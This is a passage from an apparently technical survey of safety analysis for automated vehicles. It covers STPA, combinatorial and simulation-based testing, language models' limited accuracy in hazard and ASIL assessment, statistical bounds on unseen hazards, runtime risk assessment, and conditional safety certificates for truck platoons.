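2. Analysts draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands, what carries them out and what information comes back.
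3. For each command, they look for contexts in which it would be unsafe.
4. They describe loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe command could come about and lead to a loss.

For the delivery vehicle, the hazard might be "the vehicle obstructs an emergency vehicle". Its inverse is the constraint "the vehicle must not obstruct emergency vehicles". The relevant command is the planner's instruction to pull over. STPA has four guidewords for commands:

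| The command is | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The planner does not order the vehicle to pull over when a fire engine is behind it |
| Given in the wrong context | The planner orders it onto a pavement where people are standing |
| Too early or too late | The order comes after the fire engine has already had to stop |
| Ended too soon or continued too long | The vehicle stops moving while its rear still blocks the lane |

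In a loss scenario for the first row, the microphones pick up the siren, but the planner treats standing still as the safest response to anything unusual. No component has failed, so a search for malfunctions would probably miss this scenario.

Graubohm and colleagues used STPA to find triggering conditions, in the sense of ISO 21448, for a driverless car. They started with one hazard, coming too close to pedestrians, and two hazardous behaviours, from which they derived 14 unsafe commands. Two of the commands involved human remote operators, which they set aside for separate study. The other 12 led to 103 loss scenarios. Of these, 48 did not concern ISO 21448, mainly because they involved hardware or communication faults, which ISO 26262 already covers. The team traced the remaining 55 to 18 triggering conditions.

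In one scenario, the car reacts too late to a person because its perception system supplies false information. Low sun can blind the sensors and is a possible triggering condition. Some conditions could cause more than 40 of the scenarios, and some scenarios had up to 14 possible triggering conditions. A table linking conditions to scenarios helps engineers see that fixing one weakness, such as sensitivity to glare, could address many scenarios.

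Analysts have to supply the initial hazards for STPA. Graubohm and colleagues stress that the method does not find them, although several publications on automated driving suggest that it does. The next step, deciding which behaviours lead to the hazard, is just as critical, because a team that forgets a behaviour also misses all the commands and scenarios that would have followed from it. Graubohm and colleagues list two behaviours, not braking to a stop and swerving towards the pedestrian. Comparing these with the six deviations suggests a third, accelerating towards the pedestrian. It may be covered by "not braking to a stop", but their 2020 study listed it separately.

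Other researchers have criticised STPA as random brainstorming because it offers little guidance on finding causes. Graubohm and colleagues disagree because the analyst works through specific commands and causes instead of relying on whatever comes to mind. However, they acknowledge that it is still unclear how to check whether an STPA is thorough, or how well the method scales; one hazard alone required 103 scenarios.

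Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, extended the procedure to systems that change themselves at runtime and applied it to three systems from the literature. These examples support their claim that STPA can be applied to such systems, but they do not show how many hazards the method would miss.

### Three analyses of the road-works vehicle

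Researchers have published several analyses of the road-works vehicle, which is rare for a single machine. These include the database of malfunctions, the expert analysis by Stolte and colleagues, and an STPA by Bagschik, Stolte and Maurer in *Safety Analysis based on Systems Theory applied to an Unmanned Protective Vehicle*.

| | Database | Experts | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 37 malfunctions | Planned functions of the vehicle | 6 accidents and 8 hazards |
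| Situations | 108 relevant scenes | 14 distinct scenarios | 108 contexts, later reduced to 36, plus 72 for changes of mode |
| Result | 750 hazardous events | 17 safety goals | Commands to assess in each context |

The 108 contexts in the STPA come from combining four operating modes, three states of motion, three types of road and three obstacle conditions (4 × 3 × 3 × 3). Context matters because an action such as steering is dangerous only in certain surroundings.

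The experts needed far fewer situations, but they also missed things at first. An early safety goal was that the anti-lock function must not act on the brakes when it should not. They did not add the closely related goal that it must work when needed until a later round. They would have found it immediately with a guideword list that contains "no". But they also noticed that a wrong display of the operating mode could lead to the vehicle entering the motorway lane, which a list of movements would not reveal because the display does not move the vehicle.

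Two of the eight hazards in the STPA involve no malfunction: driving unmanned in forbidden weather and driving unmanned on a hard shoulder that is too narrow. The database included such cases only because the team had deliberately added conditions outside the vehicle's limits.

The methods' totals cannot be compared, because one method counts events, another goals and another contexts. Bagschik and colleagues wrote that they knew of no measure of completeness, and proposed comparing the hazards from the database with those the experts had found. This comparison can reveal hazards missing from one list, but not those missing from both.

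### Reducing the number of combinations

Suppose the makers of the delivery vehicle combine the eight deviations with a short description of the situation:

| Factor | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Six concerning movement, two concerning signals | 8 |
| Road user | Pedestrian, cyclist, car, bus or lorry, emergency vehicle | 5 |
| Layout | Straight street, junction, crossing, single lane between parked cars | 4 |
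| Weather | Dry, light rain, frost | 3 |
| Visibility | Daylight, street lighting, low sun | 3 |

This gives 8 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 1,440 combinations. At ten minutes each, a team would need 240 hours to discuss them. One more factor with three values, such as vehicle speed, would triple the work.

Many dangers depend on only two factors, so the team could choose a smaller set of cases in which every pair of values from any two factors occurs at least once. There are 8 × 5 = 40 pairs of deviation and road user, and each case contains only one of them, so the team needs at least 40 cases. In this example, 40 are also enough. To cover every pair, the team can number the deviations a from 0 to 7 and the road users b from 0 to 4, and create one case for each combination of a and b. It then chooses the layout by the remainder of a + b after division by 4, the weather by the remainder of a + b after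 division by 3, and the visibility by the remainder of a + 2b after division by 3.

The 40 cases can miss a danger that arises only when three factors combine. If the delivery vehicle brakes improperly in front of a cyclist, the cyclist may be able to stop on a dry road but not on frost. The set contains improper braking with a cyclist only once, in one of the three weather states, so the team might see only the harmless version. Covering every combination of three values would take at least 8 × 5 × 4 = 160 cases. That is far fewer than 1,440, but it can miss dangers that need four factors.

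Grouping equivalent cases also saves work. Two values are equivalent if replacing one with the other never changes whether harm can result. Bagschik and colleagues suggest this for their database, where road width does not affect how well the vehicle accelerates. For the delivery vehicle, the team might decide that visibility does not matter for a given deviation, because a vehicle that fails to brake for a pedestrian is dangerous in any light. Merging the three visibility states leaves 480 combinations.

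This would be a mistake for some of the other deviations. If the vehicle brakes without reason, the driver behind has to react, and low sun may delay that reaction. Bagschik and colleagues warn that it is hard to prove that grouping has not missed a danger. A team can at least examine a few members of each group separately, and split the group if the results differ.

Both methods reduce the work of examining an existing table. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites an earlier finding that grouping and combinatorial selection lack a systematic way to determine meaningful coverage. The team could examine all 1,440 combinations without considering a fire hose, because the table has no row for objects lying in the street.

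### Searching in simulation

A computer can test many more cases than a team can discuss, and it can vary speeds and distances continuously. Search-based testing uses the result of each simulation to choose the next ones. For example, if a pedestrian steps out between parked cars, engineers might vary when the pedestrian steps out, the walking speed and the vehicle's speed. The program simulates 50 random scenarios and scores each by the smallest gap between vehicle and pedestrian. It keeps the ten with the smallest gaps, changes their values slightly and simulates them again. After some rounds the gap may reach zero, which means the search has found a collision.

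The search tends to return close variations of what it has already found. For example, it may return 200 collisions that differ only by a tenth of a second or so in when the pedestrian steps out. *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes scenario diversity and test sufficiency as continuing challenges for search-based methods. Some researchers try to vary the vehicle's behaviour more, while others measure how much of the physical area the tests have covered.

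*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) explains that concentrating on critical scenarios also assumes that a vehicle which passes the most critical cases would, with high probability, pass the less critical ones. This is plausible for braking, since a vehicle that can stop within 10 m can also stop within 20 m. It is less plausible for a neural network, which may recognise a pedestrian 10 m away in front of a plain wall but miss one 20 m away in front of a poster.

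The search can also only find combinations of the values it is given. According to *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026), users of simulation-based search generally choose the scenario parameters themselves, without drawing directly on crash records. Coverage of 100% would therefore mean only that the tests covered everything the users had thought of. There is also little agreement on how much coverage to aim for. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of testing in the automated driving industry, found only one study on the completeness of testing, and lists appropriate coverage targets and achievable coverage as open questions.

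### Language models as analysts

Language models are trained on accounts of far more accidents than any one engineer has read about, so they could plausibly suggest missing rows and columns. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes an STPA tool in which a language model fills in a fixed structure, and reports an analysis of the tool itself. The analysis lists 13 losses, 15 hazards and 156 possible unsafe commands. It links every hazard to at least one unsafe command, and every unsafe command to a hazard and a constraint.

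These perfect figures come from the program's design, as the paper acknowledges. The program creates an entry for every combination of controller, command and guideword, and then a constraint for each applicable entry. The figures therefore show that the table has no empty cells, but not that it contains the right controllers or hazards. The model also marked none of the 156 entries as inapplicable, which is a little suspicious, since some commands do no harm if they come slightly early. In a separate comparison on three hardware systems, thoroughness varied more than threefold between models from five vendors, so someone who used only one model could easily misjudge the size of the problem.

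In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared language models with human experts. They collected 3,000 cases from industrial hazard analyses, all concerning a vehicle that drives off or accelerates unintentionally. The cases varied in conditions such as the weather, speeds and other road users. Nine models had to describe the hazard and the people at risk, then rate each case under ISO 26262.

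| Task | Best result, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| Naming everyone at risk | 1.000 |
| Explaining how the situation leads to the hazardous event | 0.200 |
| Assigning the ASIL, with rare levels counting as much as common ones | 0.261 |

The first two scores come from another language model that compared the answers with the experts' texts. Its scores correlated strongly with those of certified engineers on 180 sampled outputs. The experts are also an imperfect standard, since two reviewers agreed on about 90% of the annotations and a senior engineer settled the rest.

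Asking the models to write out their reasoning first made them more likely to wrongly label a case QM, the rating below ASIL A. Across all nine models, they gave this label to 41.0% of the cases that needed ASIL A, B or C, up from 14.9%. The error is serious because it could end the safety work on a case before that work has properly begun.

Wu and colleagues conclude that current models are better suited to exploring hazards and supporting documentation than to assessing risk on their own. The claim about exploring hazards needs some caution, because the benchmark supplied both the malfunction and the situation. It did not test whether a model would think of a situation that the experts had missed, which is the help a team needs most. For now, teams could sensibly ask several models for additions to the list and have engineers judge every suggestion.

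### When to stop

Experts usually stop adding to the list when they run out of new ideas. Stolte and colleagues describe a rule in which experts challenge every hazardous scenario, and the list is probably complete if this produces no new safety goals. They also checked the ASIL ratings of scenarios that shared a goal, because a missing scenario can require a higher rating without requiring a new goal. The rule takes little effort and is reasonable for a vehicle with a narrow task, but it depends on what the experts can think of, so a tired team would satisfy it sooner.

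ISO 21448 divides scenarios into four areas, according to whether the developers know them and whether they are hazardous:

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | Area 1: a pedestrian on a crossing in daylight | Area 4: a person in a carnival costume, whom the vehicle happens to recognise |
| Hazardous | Area 2: a pedestrian against low sun | Area 3: a fire hose across the street |

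The examples in the right-hand column illustrate unknown scenarios, although they became known once somebody thought of them. Analysis and testing move scenarios from the right-hand column to the left by making them known. Design changes and tighter operating limits make known hazardous scenarios non-hazardous, for instance by having the delivery vehicle slow down when the sun blinds its camera. Developers can stop when the remaining risk from areas 2 and 3 is acceptable. They can measure the risk from area 2 directly, but they have to estimate the risk from area 3 using indirect evidence.

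#### The chance of a new type of event

Suppose the makers have logged 500 unexpected events and sorted them by type, and 20 of the events are of types seen only once. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next event is of a new type:

20/500 = 4%

If any one of the 500 events had arrived last, it would have been new only if no other event shared its type. This is true of 20 of them, so the next event has about a 1 in 25 chance of being a new type. If the vehicles log an event every 20 hours on average, the makers should expect a new type about every 500 hours.

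The estimate shows how often something new will happen, but not how many types are missing or how bad they are. The 4% could consist of five fairly common types or thousands of rare ones. It helps to repeat the calculation as the log grows. If the estimate is still 3.8% after 1,000 events, the dangers are probably heavy-tailed, and waiting for a complete log is unrealistic.

The calculation assumes that the next event comes from the same conditions as the previous ones. It fails if the vehicles move to another town, winter begins or the software changes. It also assumes that events are independent. A street festival that produces 30 nearly identical events makes the log look more repetitive than ordinary traffic is.

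The estimate also depends on what counts as a type. If the makers put all 500 events into one type, the estimate is zero, and if they describe every event so precisely that no two match, it is 100%. They should therefore define the types before counting, preferably so that each new type would require a new entry in the list.

#### An upper bound when nothing has happened

The log may contain no serious events, such as injuries. If they occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). Setting this to 5% gives λ ≈ 3/n, which is the 95% upper bound on the rate. After 10,000 hours without an injury, the makers can claim that the rate is below 3 in 10,000 hours, or about one injury in 3,300 hours. That would be a poor safety record for a parcel service. To support a claim of less than one injury in a million hours, they would need three million hours without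 one. A fleet of 100 vehicles driving ten hours a day would take more than eight years to accumulate that many hours.

An advantage of this estimate is that the makers can define the event by its outcome. "An injury" includes injuries from causes nobody has imagined, so the bound covers area 3 as well as area 2.

The bound also has several weaknesses:

- It applies to the mixture of conditions in which the vehicles drove. If only 100 of the 10,000 hours were on frost, the bound for frost is 3/100, or one injury in 33 hours.
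- It assumes that somebody notices every event. If the makers learn of only half the injuries, the bound doubles.
- It assumes that the vehicle stays the same. Strictly speaking, a software update resets the count to zero, unless the makers can show that the change does not affect the risk.
- The makers must not choose the period after seeing the data. Counting from the day after the last accident will always give a period without accidents.

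### Reopening the list

Operating data should therefore change the list as well as test it. When an event fits no entry, the makers should reopen the list and ask why the event was missing, because the reason often points to other gaps. The robotaxi that drove into the back half of an articulated bus is an example. In the delivery vehicle's table, an articulated bus would belong to "bus or lorry", and a team might have examined that group using a rigid bus. The accident shows that the group was too broad, so the team should split it and re-examine every deviation and layout for articulated buses. It should also consider other vehicles that bend or tow something, such as a car with a trailer.

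An entry may also need revision even if nothing new has happened. In the earlier example with invented figures, the vehicle was allowed to show a dangerous behaviour in one in 10,000 of the situations concerned, because they arose on only one trip in a hundred. If the log shows that they arise on one trip in 20, the limit falls to one in 50,000. An unchanged vehicle that met the old limit may then fail the new one.

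The team should reopen the list when the vehicle or its surroundings change, without waiting for an event to occur. A new town may have trams, a new sensor may have different weaknesses, and another company may begin operating vehicles that behave differently in narrow streets. Checking which factors, groups and assumptions each change affects takes much less work than repeating the whole analysis.

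The vehicle's own log is not enough. If a delivery vehicle does not recognise a fire engine, it may record the blocked street as an ordinary stop, and neither estimate would include the blockage. In San Francisco, emergency responders counted the robotaxis that got in their way. The makers need a way for fire crews, bus drivers and residents to report such events, and somebody has to compare those reports with the list.

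## Assessing risk and compatibility at runtime

A list of critical combinations may record that driving at 10 m/s is safe on one street and dangerous on another, but engineers who fix the vehicle's speed at design time do not know which street it will be on. They can assume the worst, which makes the vehicle drive everywhere as if someone might step out a few metres ahead on a wet road, or they can let the vehicle assess during operation how dangerous its current situation is. *Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities* (Reich, Schneider et al., 2020) recommends the second approach. The vehicle then plans only for the worst that could happen where it is now.

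### What worst-case assumptions cost

Fraunhofer IESE, a German research institute for software engineering, says that vehicles drive more slowly when their calculations assume the worst case. *Towards Dynamic Safety Management for Autonomous Systems* (Weiss and Trapp, 2019) argues that strict worst-case assumptions also make it impossible to develop autonomous systems at a reasonable cost. The paper instead proposes *dynamic safety management*, in which a system assesses its own safety during operation and adjusts its performance to the current risk.

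Engineers can also avoid the worst cases by narrowing the operational design domain, but this makes the system less useful. Diemert and Weber remark that a parcel robot would be safest if it never left the garage. Even a narrow domain can change after the analysis is finished. In their example, a city paints the edges of some pavements red to mark no-stopping zones, and the robot may no longer recognise where the pavement ends.

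Some information does not exist at design time. For example, a lorry maker cannot know which other lorry its product will follow at close range, or how accurately that lorry measures its speed.

*Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024) divides the work at runtime into separate tasks. *Dynamic risk assessment* estimates how dangerous the current situation is and how dangerous each intended behaviour would be in it. *Dynamic capability assessment* establishes what the system and its partners can currently do reliably, given worn brakes, a dirty camera or a weak radio link. *Dynamic risk control* uses both results to choose a plan. Drivers do much the same when they slow down because the road looks bad or the brakes feel soft.

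Such a system could, for example, adjust the parameters of the RSS distance rules, which are normally fixed during development. In ordinary traffic, human drivers often keep less distance than these rules require, so a vehicle that always follows them can be overly cautious. Schneider and colleagues suggest adjusting the parameters during the drive. *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems*, a 2025 essay, finds that systems which reconfigure themselves still rarely consider estimated risk when deciding what to change.

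### The risk of the next manoeuvre

Feth (2020), in *Dynamic Behavior Risk Assessment for Autonomous Systems*, gives the basic argument for assessing risk during operation. An autonomous system has to behave adequately in situations that nobody thought of, so engineers cannot analyse all its behaviour in advance. They can, however, give it a method for assessing a behaviour when the situation arises. The method has four steps:

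1. Detect the kind of situation, such as a bus standing at the kerb.
2. Predict what other people may do in it.
3. Estimate the risk of each available action.
4. Compare the estimates with a limit and rule out the actions that exceed it.

The following figures are invented to illustrate the steps. The faster delivery vehicle from the stopping-distance example travels at 10 m/s. The probability that a pedestrian steps out in front of it is 0.01 on an ordinary stretch of street and 0.2 beside a stopped bus. If somebody steps out, the vehicle hits them with probability 0.5 at 10 m/s and 0.04 at 5 m/s. The limit on the probability of a collision is 0.01 per stretch.

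| Situation and action | Calculation | Probability of a collision | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stretch at 10 m/s | 0.01 × 0.5 | 0.005 | Yes |
| Stopped bus at 10 m/s | 0.2 × 0.5 | 0.1 | No |
| Stopped bus at 5 m/s | 0.2 × 0.04 | 0.008 | Yes |

The vehicle may keep its speed on the ordinary stretch but has to slow down for the bus. A vehicle that could not detect buses would have to assume one could be anywhere and always drive at 5 m/s. On a 3 km route with four stopped buses, each requiring 50 m of slow driving, it would take ten minutes, while a vehicle that could detect them would take a little over five.

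The vehicle does not have to be certain that it has seen a bus. Suppose its camera gives a probability q that the large shape at the kerb is a stopped bus and not a parked lorry, beside which the ordinary probability applies. The risk at 10 m/s is then

0.5 × (0.2q + 0.01(1 − q)) = 0.005 + 0.095q.

This exceeds the limit when q is above about 0.05. The vehicle should therefore slow down even if a bus is quite unlikely, because slowing down unnecessarily delays it by only a few seconds.

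The example leaves out severity, which is also part of risk. An impact at 5 m/s usually causes less severe injuries than one at 10 m/s, so slowing down helps more than the table shows. But slowing down can also endanger a cyclist close behind, so a full assessment would include that cyclist in the estimate for each action.

### Predicting a step into the road

According to Schneider and colleagues, Feth's dissertation added to the general argument a taxonomy of dynamic risk assessment and an application that rates collision risks in automated driving by controllability and severity. Feth's measures had to work in many different situations, so they left out anything specific to one, such as road layout, weather, traffic rules and how people react to one another. This is a serious limitation when a pedestrian could step out from behind a bus. Until the pedestrian does, nobody is on a collision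 course, and a measure that uses only positions and speeds gives the same result with or without the bus.

SINADRA (Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment; Reich and Trapp, 2020) extends this work by adding knowledge about the vehicle's surroundings. Reich and Trapp want the vehicle to reason about uncertain information roughly as a person does, so they use Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects. Each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on its causes, and observing one variable changes the probabilities of the others.

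Knowing more about a situation does not always allow a vehicle to go faster. In the bus example, "doors open" could be one cause of "pedestrian steps out". Suppose half of all stopped buses have their doors open, and the probability of somebody stepping out is 0.35 with open doors and 0.05 with closed doors. The average is still 0.2, but with open doors the risk at 5 m/s is 0.35 × 0.04 = 0.014. This exceeds the limit, so the vehicle has to drive below 5 m/s when the doors are open, and the average alone would not show this.

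In *Towards a Software Component to Perform Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment*, Reich, Wellstein and colleagues (2021) implemented SINADRA as open-source software. The program detects the class of situation, predicts another road user's intention with a Bayesian network, uses that prediction to generate a range of possible trajectories, and assesses the risk. They demonstrated it in the driving simulator CARLA by estimating the risk that a vehicle in front would brake. The demonstration shows how the steps fit together for one manoeuvre, but does not test whether the predicted probabilities match those on real roads.

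*Stochastic MPC with Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment for Autonomous Driving*, a 2023 conference paper, connects SINADRA to the software that controls the vehicle's movement. The Bayesian network predicts how a nearby road user will probably behave, and the controller plans so that the probability of breaking a safety constraint stays below a chosen value. If the vehicle breaks a constraint anyway, an emergency braking assistant takes over.

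Other researchers train neural networks to estimate risk. In *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Vehicles of Higher Automation Levels by Deep Learning*, Feth, Akram and colleagues (2018) trained one on camera images, depth information and a risk measure for each traffic scene, so that it could estimate risk from stereo camera images. Patel also learns risk indicators from data in *Learning-based Dynamic Risk Indicators (LADRI) for Risk Prediction in Automated Driving Systems*, a dissertation defended in December 2024. Learning saves engineers from thinking of every relevant cause. But a trained neural network has no entry like the 0.2 in a Bayesian network, which an engineer who doubts it can correct by counting pedestrians at bus stops.

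The vehicle also needs to estimate how well it can see. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, built a Bayesian network to do this. They used a hazard analysis and fault trees, which trace a failure back to its possible causes, to find the environmental conditions that affect a component's performance. The network combines these conditions with the uncertainty in the data and in the trained model. During operation, it uses live observations of the environment to calculate the component's expected performance and how much it might vary. Their case study is the object detector of a self-parking car. A similar network could give the delivery vehicle a more realistic value of q at dusk than the detector's own confidence.

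### Where the limit comes from

The limit of 0.01 keeps the arithmetic simple but would be far too high for a real vehicle. A vehicle that passed ten stopped buses a day at 5 m/s, with a collision probability of 0.008 each time, would hit somebody about every twelve days. The limit for a single manoeuvre therefore has to be derived from a limit for the whole operation.

*Risk Management Core* (Salem, Kirschbaum et al., 2024) proposes a process for comparing actual with accepted risk. Engineers identify hazardous events, estimate their risk, compare it with acceptance criteria, and add safety measures until the risk is low enough. They do this mainly during development, so the process complements an estimator like SINADRA.

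Let T be the target behaviour, meaning what the vehicle is supposed to do, and H the hazardous behaviour. Engineers must first deal with the risk from T ∩ H, which is behaviour that the designers specified but that can still cause harm. They then consider H \ T, the hazardous departures from the specification. The two risks together must stay below the limit.

Salem and colleagues give the example of a vehicle approaching a pedestrian crossing. Its rules treat any pedestrian near the crossing as intending to use it, so the vehicle must stop. If somebody walks across the road a little way before the crossing, the rule does not apply, and the vehicle continues as specified and may hit them.

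They then estimate the risk for a fleet of 1,000 vans in Berlin, each operating 22 hours a day. They assume three near misses per van each year, of which one in 3,000 is fatal. That gives one death a year in about 8 million hours of driving, or 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. For human drivers, they take one recorded pedestrian death at Berlin's crossings in six years and divide it by the city's total driving time, which gives 4.64 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. The vans would be about 270 times as dangerous as human drivers, so the rules have to change to require inferring from the traffic context whether a pedestrian intends to cross.

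The paper presents the figures as rough estimates that only illustrate the method. A second death in those six years would have doubled the figure for human drivers. The paper also gives Berlin's annual mileage as 8.6 million kilometres, apparently a misprint for 8.6 billion, which its result requires and which is more plausible for a city of that size. With the printed mileage, the vans would appear safer than human drivers.

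Salem and colleagues evaluated the process by checking it against 13 requirements they had drawn from existing safety standards. This shows that the process covers the steps the standards call for, but not that engineers who follow it build safer vehicles.

Such a limit becomes extremely small when converted to a limit for a single manoeuvre. Suppose the vans may cause at most 4.64 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per hour beside buses, the figure given above, and each van passes ten stopped buses an hour. The probability of a death could then be at most about one in 20 billion per bus. A fleet would have to pass more than 60 billion buses without a death to demonstrate this, by the rule for events that have not yet happened. Engineers can therefore only check the factors separately. People step out from behind buses often enough for engineers to count, and a test track can be used to measure how often the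 vehicle stops in time for a dummy.

Even a well-supported risk estimate does not determine how much weight each person's risk should get. A delivery vehicle might move away from the bus and towards an oncoming cyclist, reducing the pedestrian's risk and increasing the cyclist's. Salem and colleagues point out that Germany's ethics commission on automated driving prohibits distinguishing between people by age or sex in an unavoidable accident, and prohibits offsetting victims against one another. They leave the acceptance criteria to negotiation in society. A talk abstract from SafeTRANS, a German network for safe transport systems, describes the resulting rules as an "artificial morality" and calls for research on aligning them with individual and social values.

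The lack of an agreed limit does not necessarily make runtime assessment premature. A vehicle with a fixed speed of 10 m/s also imposes some risk on pedestrians beside buses, and its designers accepted that risk when they chose the speed. An explicit limit at least gives residents and regulators a number to dispute.

### When the risk model is wrong

More seriously, the risk model can fail in the situation it is needed for, as when the robotaxi lost track of the pedestrian underneath it. If the delivery vehicle does not recognise the bus, it calculates a collision probability of 0.005 when the true value is 0.1.

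The model may also have no information about the situation. In *Risk Structures*, Gleirscher (2019) notes that a runtime risk model often labels only some of the possible states as safe or dangerous. Designers can allow every state that is not labelled dangerous, as Gleirscher's framework does, or forbid every state that is not labelled safe, which Gleirscher considers too restrictive in some cases. Under the first approach, the delivery vehicle would drive over the fire hose.

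One remedy is to raise the estimated risk when perception is uncertain. Schneider and colleagues mention methods that estimate the probability that a network's current output is wrong, or that check how closely the current input resembles the training data. They report that the uncertainty is often high enough that the vehicle would react too frequently, bringing back the slow driving that runtime assessment was meant to avoid. Combining the uncertainty over several moments can reduce these reactions. Frameworks for AI agents use a comparable margin. The one described in *CENTRY* (2026) permits an action only if the agent's capacity exceeds its estimated unobserved risk by a set amount.

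Feth and colleagues also suggest using their camera-based estimate alongside systems that calculate risk from radar or lidar, because different kinds of sensor are less likely to fail together. Low sun can blind a camera without affecting radar. But neither sensor can detect a pedestrian behind the bus, so both estimates can be wrong in the same way.

Schneider and colleagues' main safeguard is a simple, conventionally built final layer, such as emergency braking. This layer is responsible for safety, and the more intelligent layers before it should be good enough that it hardly ever has to act. This is convincing for hazards that develop slowly, but less so for a pedestrian who steps out 5 m ahead, because the delivery vehicle needs 15 m to stop from 10 m/s on a dry road. To rule out this collision, the final layer would have to limit the speed beside every large vehicle, which again means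 assuming the worst case.

The harm a wrong risk estimate can do therefore depends on what the estimate is allowed to change. An estimate that can only slow the vehicle below a fixed safe speed will mostly cause delays when it is wrong, although unnecessary braking can also cause accidents. If the estimate can also let the vehicle exceed that speed, an error can kill somebody. Reich and colleagues require a monitor that replaces a worst-case assumption to meet the integrity level required for the hazard, which can be ASIL D. Schneider and colleagues consider it an open research question whether any safety measures for AI-based models are as effective as those for conventional software. Until researchers answer it, engineers have a good case for using learned risk estimates to make a vehicle drive more cautiously, but a weak one for using them to relax its limits.

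### Certificates with conditions

Assessing capabilities is easier to do with conventional methods, and it also helps when machines from different makers have to work together. A *conditional safety certificate*, or ConSert, is a safety guarantee that holds only if stated conditions are met. It has three kinds of entry:

- A *guarantee* is a safety property that the machine promises to others, such as a maximum error in the speed it reports.
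- A *demand* is a property that the machine requires from another system.
- *Runtime evidence* is a condition that the machine checks during operation, such as whether a sensor is working.

Safety experts or an authorised body check the argument behind the certificate before the machine goes into use, as they would for an ordinary certificate. During operation, the machine only has to check which conditions hold, using simple "and" and "or" logic. Schneider and colleagues therefore expect that engineers can build this part to a high integrity level without much difficulty.

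One example is a round baler, which a tractor pulls across a field to press cut grass into bales. A modern baler can control the tractor's speed and steering, even if another company built the tractor. The makers could agree that the baling application is responsible for the safety of the whole combination. The baler's maker would then analyse hazards such as unwanted acceleration of the tractor. It would use conventional engineering to address causes inside the baler and turn causes outside it into demands on the other machines. In the field, the machines that depend on no others determine their guarantees first and pass them up to the baling application, which might set a lower top speed if the guarantees are weak.

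### Two trucks in a platoon

Reich and colleagues work through a similar arrangement for two trucks. A person drives the leading truck, and the second follows automatically at a short distance to save fuel. The hazard is a gap shorter than the RSS minimum distance, and the team rates it ASIL D. The gap depends on both trucks, so the team had to analyse the hazard for the pair and then divide the requirements between them.

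They give the follower overall responsibility because only it can make the platoon safe if the radio link fails. The leader contributes its speed, which its own sensors can measure much better than the follower can from behind. The follower's certificate offers two levels of platooning. Both require a radio delay under 300 ms and a working measurement of the follower's own speed. The better level also requires that the leader overstate its speed by no more than 2 km/h, while the other allows up to 4 km/h.

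The trucks then work out what they may do together in a fixed order:

1. The leader checks its two sources of speed, the wheel sensors and a calculation from the engine speed. If both work, it guarantees an error of at most 2 km/h. With only the engine calculation, it guarantees 4 km/h.
2. The leader sends this guarantee to the follower, which compares it with its demands.
3. The follower checks the radio delay and its own speed measurement.
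4. The follower selects the best level whose conditions all hold and sets the gap accordingly.

| Condition of the trucks | Leader's guarantee | Permitted function |
|---|---|---|
| Everything works | Error up to 2 km/h | Platooning with a small gap |
| The leader's wheel sensors fail | Error up to 4 km/h | Platooning with a medium gap |
| Both of the leader's speed sources fail | None | No platooning |
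| The radio delay exceeds 300 ms | Error up to 2 km/h | No platooning |

The RSS formula shows roughly how much this flexibility helps. Suppose both trucks travel at 80 km/h, the leader can brake at up to 9.8 m/s², the follower can be counted on for only 6 m/s², and the only delay is the 300 ms for the radio. These figures are illustrative, although Reich and colleagues also use 9.8 m/s² as an example worst-case assumption. The minimum gap is about 24 m at the better level and 25 m at the other, so losing the wheel sensors adds only about a metre. Without the intermediate level, the trucks would have to end the platoon.

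The gap at the better level could shrink further, from 24 m to 14 m, if the follower had data showing that the leader could brake at no more than 7 m/s², perhaps because of its load. Reich and colleagues monitor the speeds and the radio delay but assume worst-case braking for both trucks, so this version of the certificates does not include the information needed for the largest saving.

The certificates come from a larger collection of data that Reich and colleagues call a *Digital Dependability Identity*. It contains claims about how dependable a system or component is, the evidence for those claims, and the demands that other systems must meet for the claims to hold. In ordinary practice, safety arguments have no formal link to the analyses that support them, so an engineer who changes an analysis may not notice that a claim no longer holds. The identity includes formal links between the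 two. Engineers create it during design, have it certified when the product is released and maintain it while the product is in use.

A truck on the road carries a reduced runtime version, with the certificate and the means to match demands and check conditions, but without the fault trees and test reports, which it does not need. This connection between design and operation is still uncommon. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) finds that methods for updating safety arguments during operation generally lack a strong link to design-time verification results.

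Reich and colleagues show how to derive the certificates for an industrial case, but they do not report how the trucks performed on the road. Their example supports the claim that engineers can build such certificates from familiar safety analyses, but it gives no evidence of how often two certified trucks would still run into a problem that neither maker had considered.

### Partners that nobody planned for

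According to Schneider and colleagues, the main limit of the certificates is that the method divides an unknown context into a series of foreseen variants. The trucks may never have encountered each other, but both makers knew about platooning and agreed on what "speed error" means. Two machines without a common vocabulary cannot compare a guarantee with a demand. Schneider and colleagues consider the lack of formats and protocols a significant obstacle today.

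A certificate can at least handle an unsuitable partner safely. If a truck's demands are not met, no guarantee for platooning holds, and the driver of the second truck takes over or keeps a normal distance. The two trucks use more fuel than they would in a platoon, but nobody is in more danger than before.

The two delivery vehicles deadlocked between parked cars cannot separate so easily. Dynamic risk assessment does not resolve the deadlock either, because each vehicle correctly estimates that its collision risk is lowest when it stands still.

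Schneider and colleagues want one system to organise each cooperation and be responsible for it while it lasts. For the narrow street, the makers could agree that the vehicle with more room behind it reverses while the other directs the manoeuvre. They could then write certificates that set requirements for each vehicle's positioning accuracy and rear view, but only if someone has anticipated the situation.

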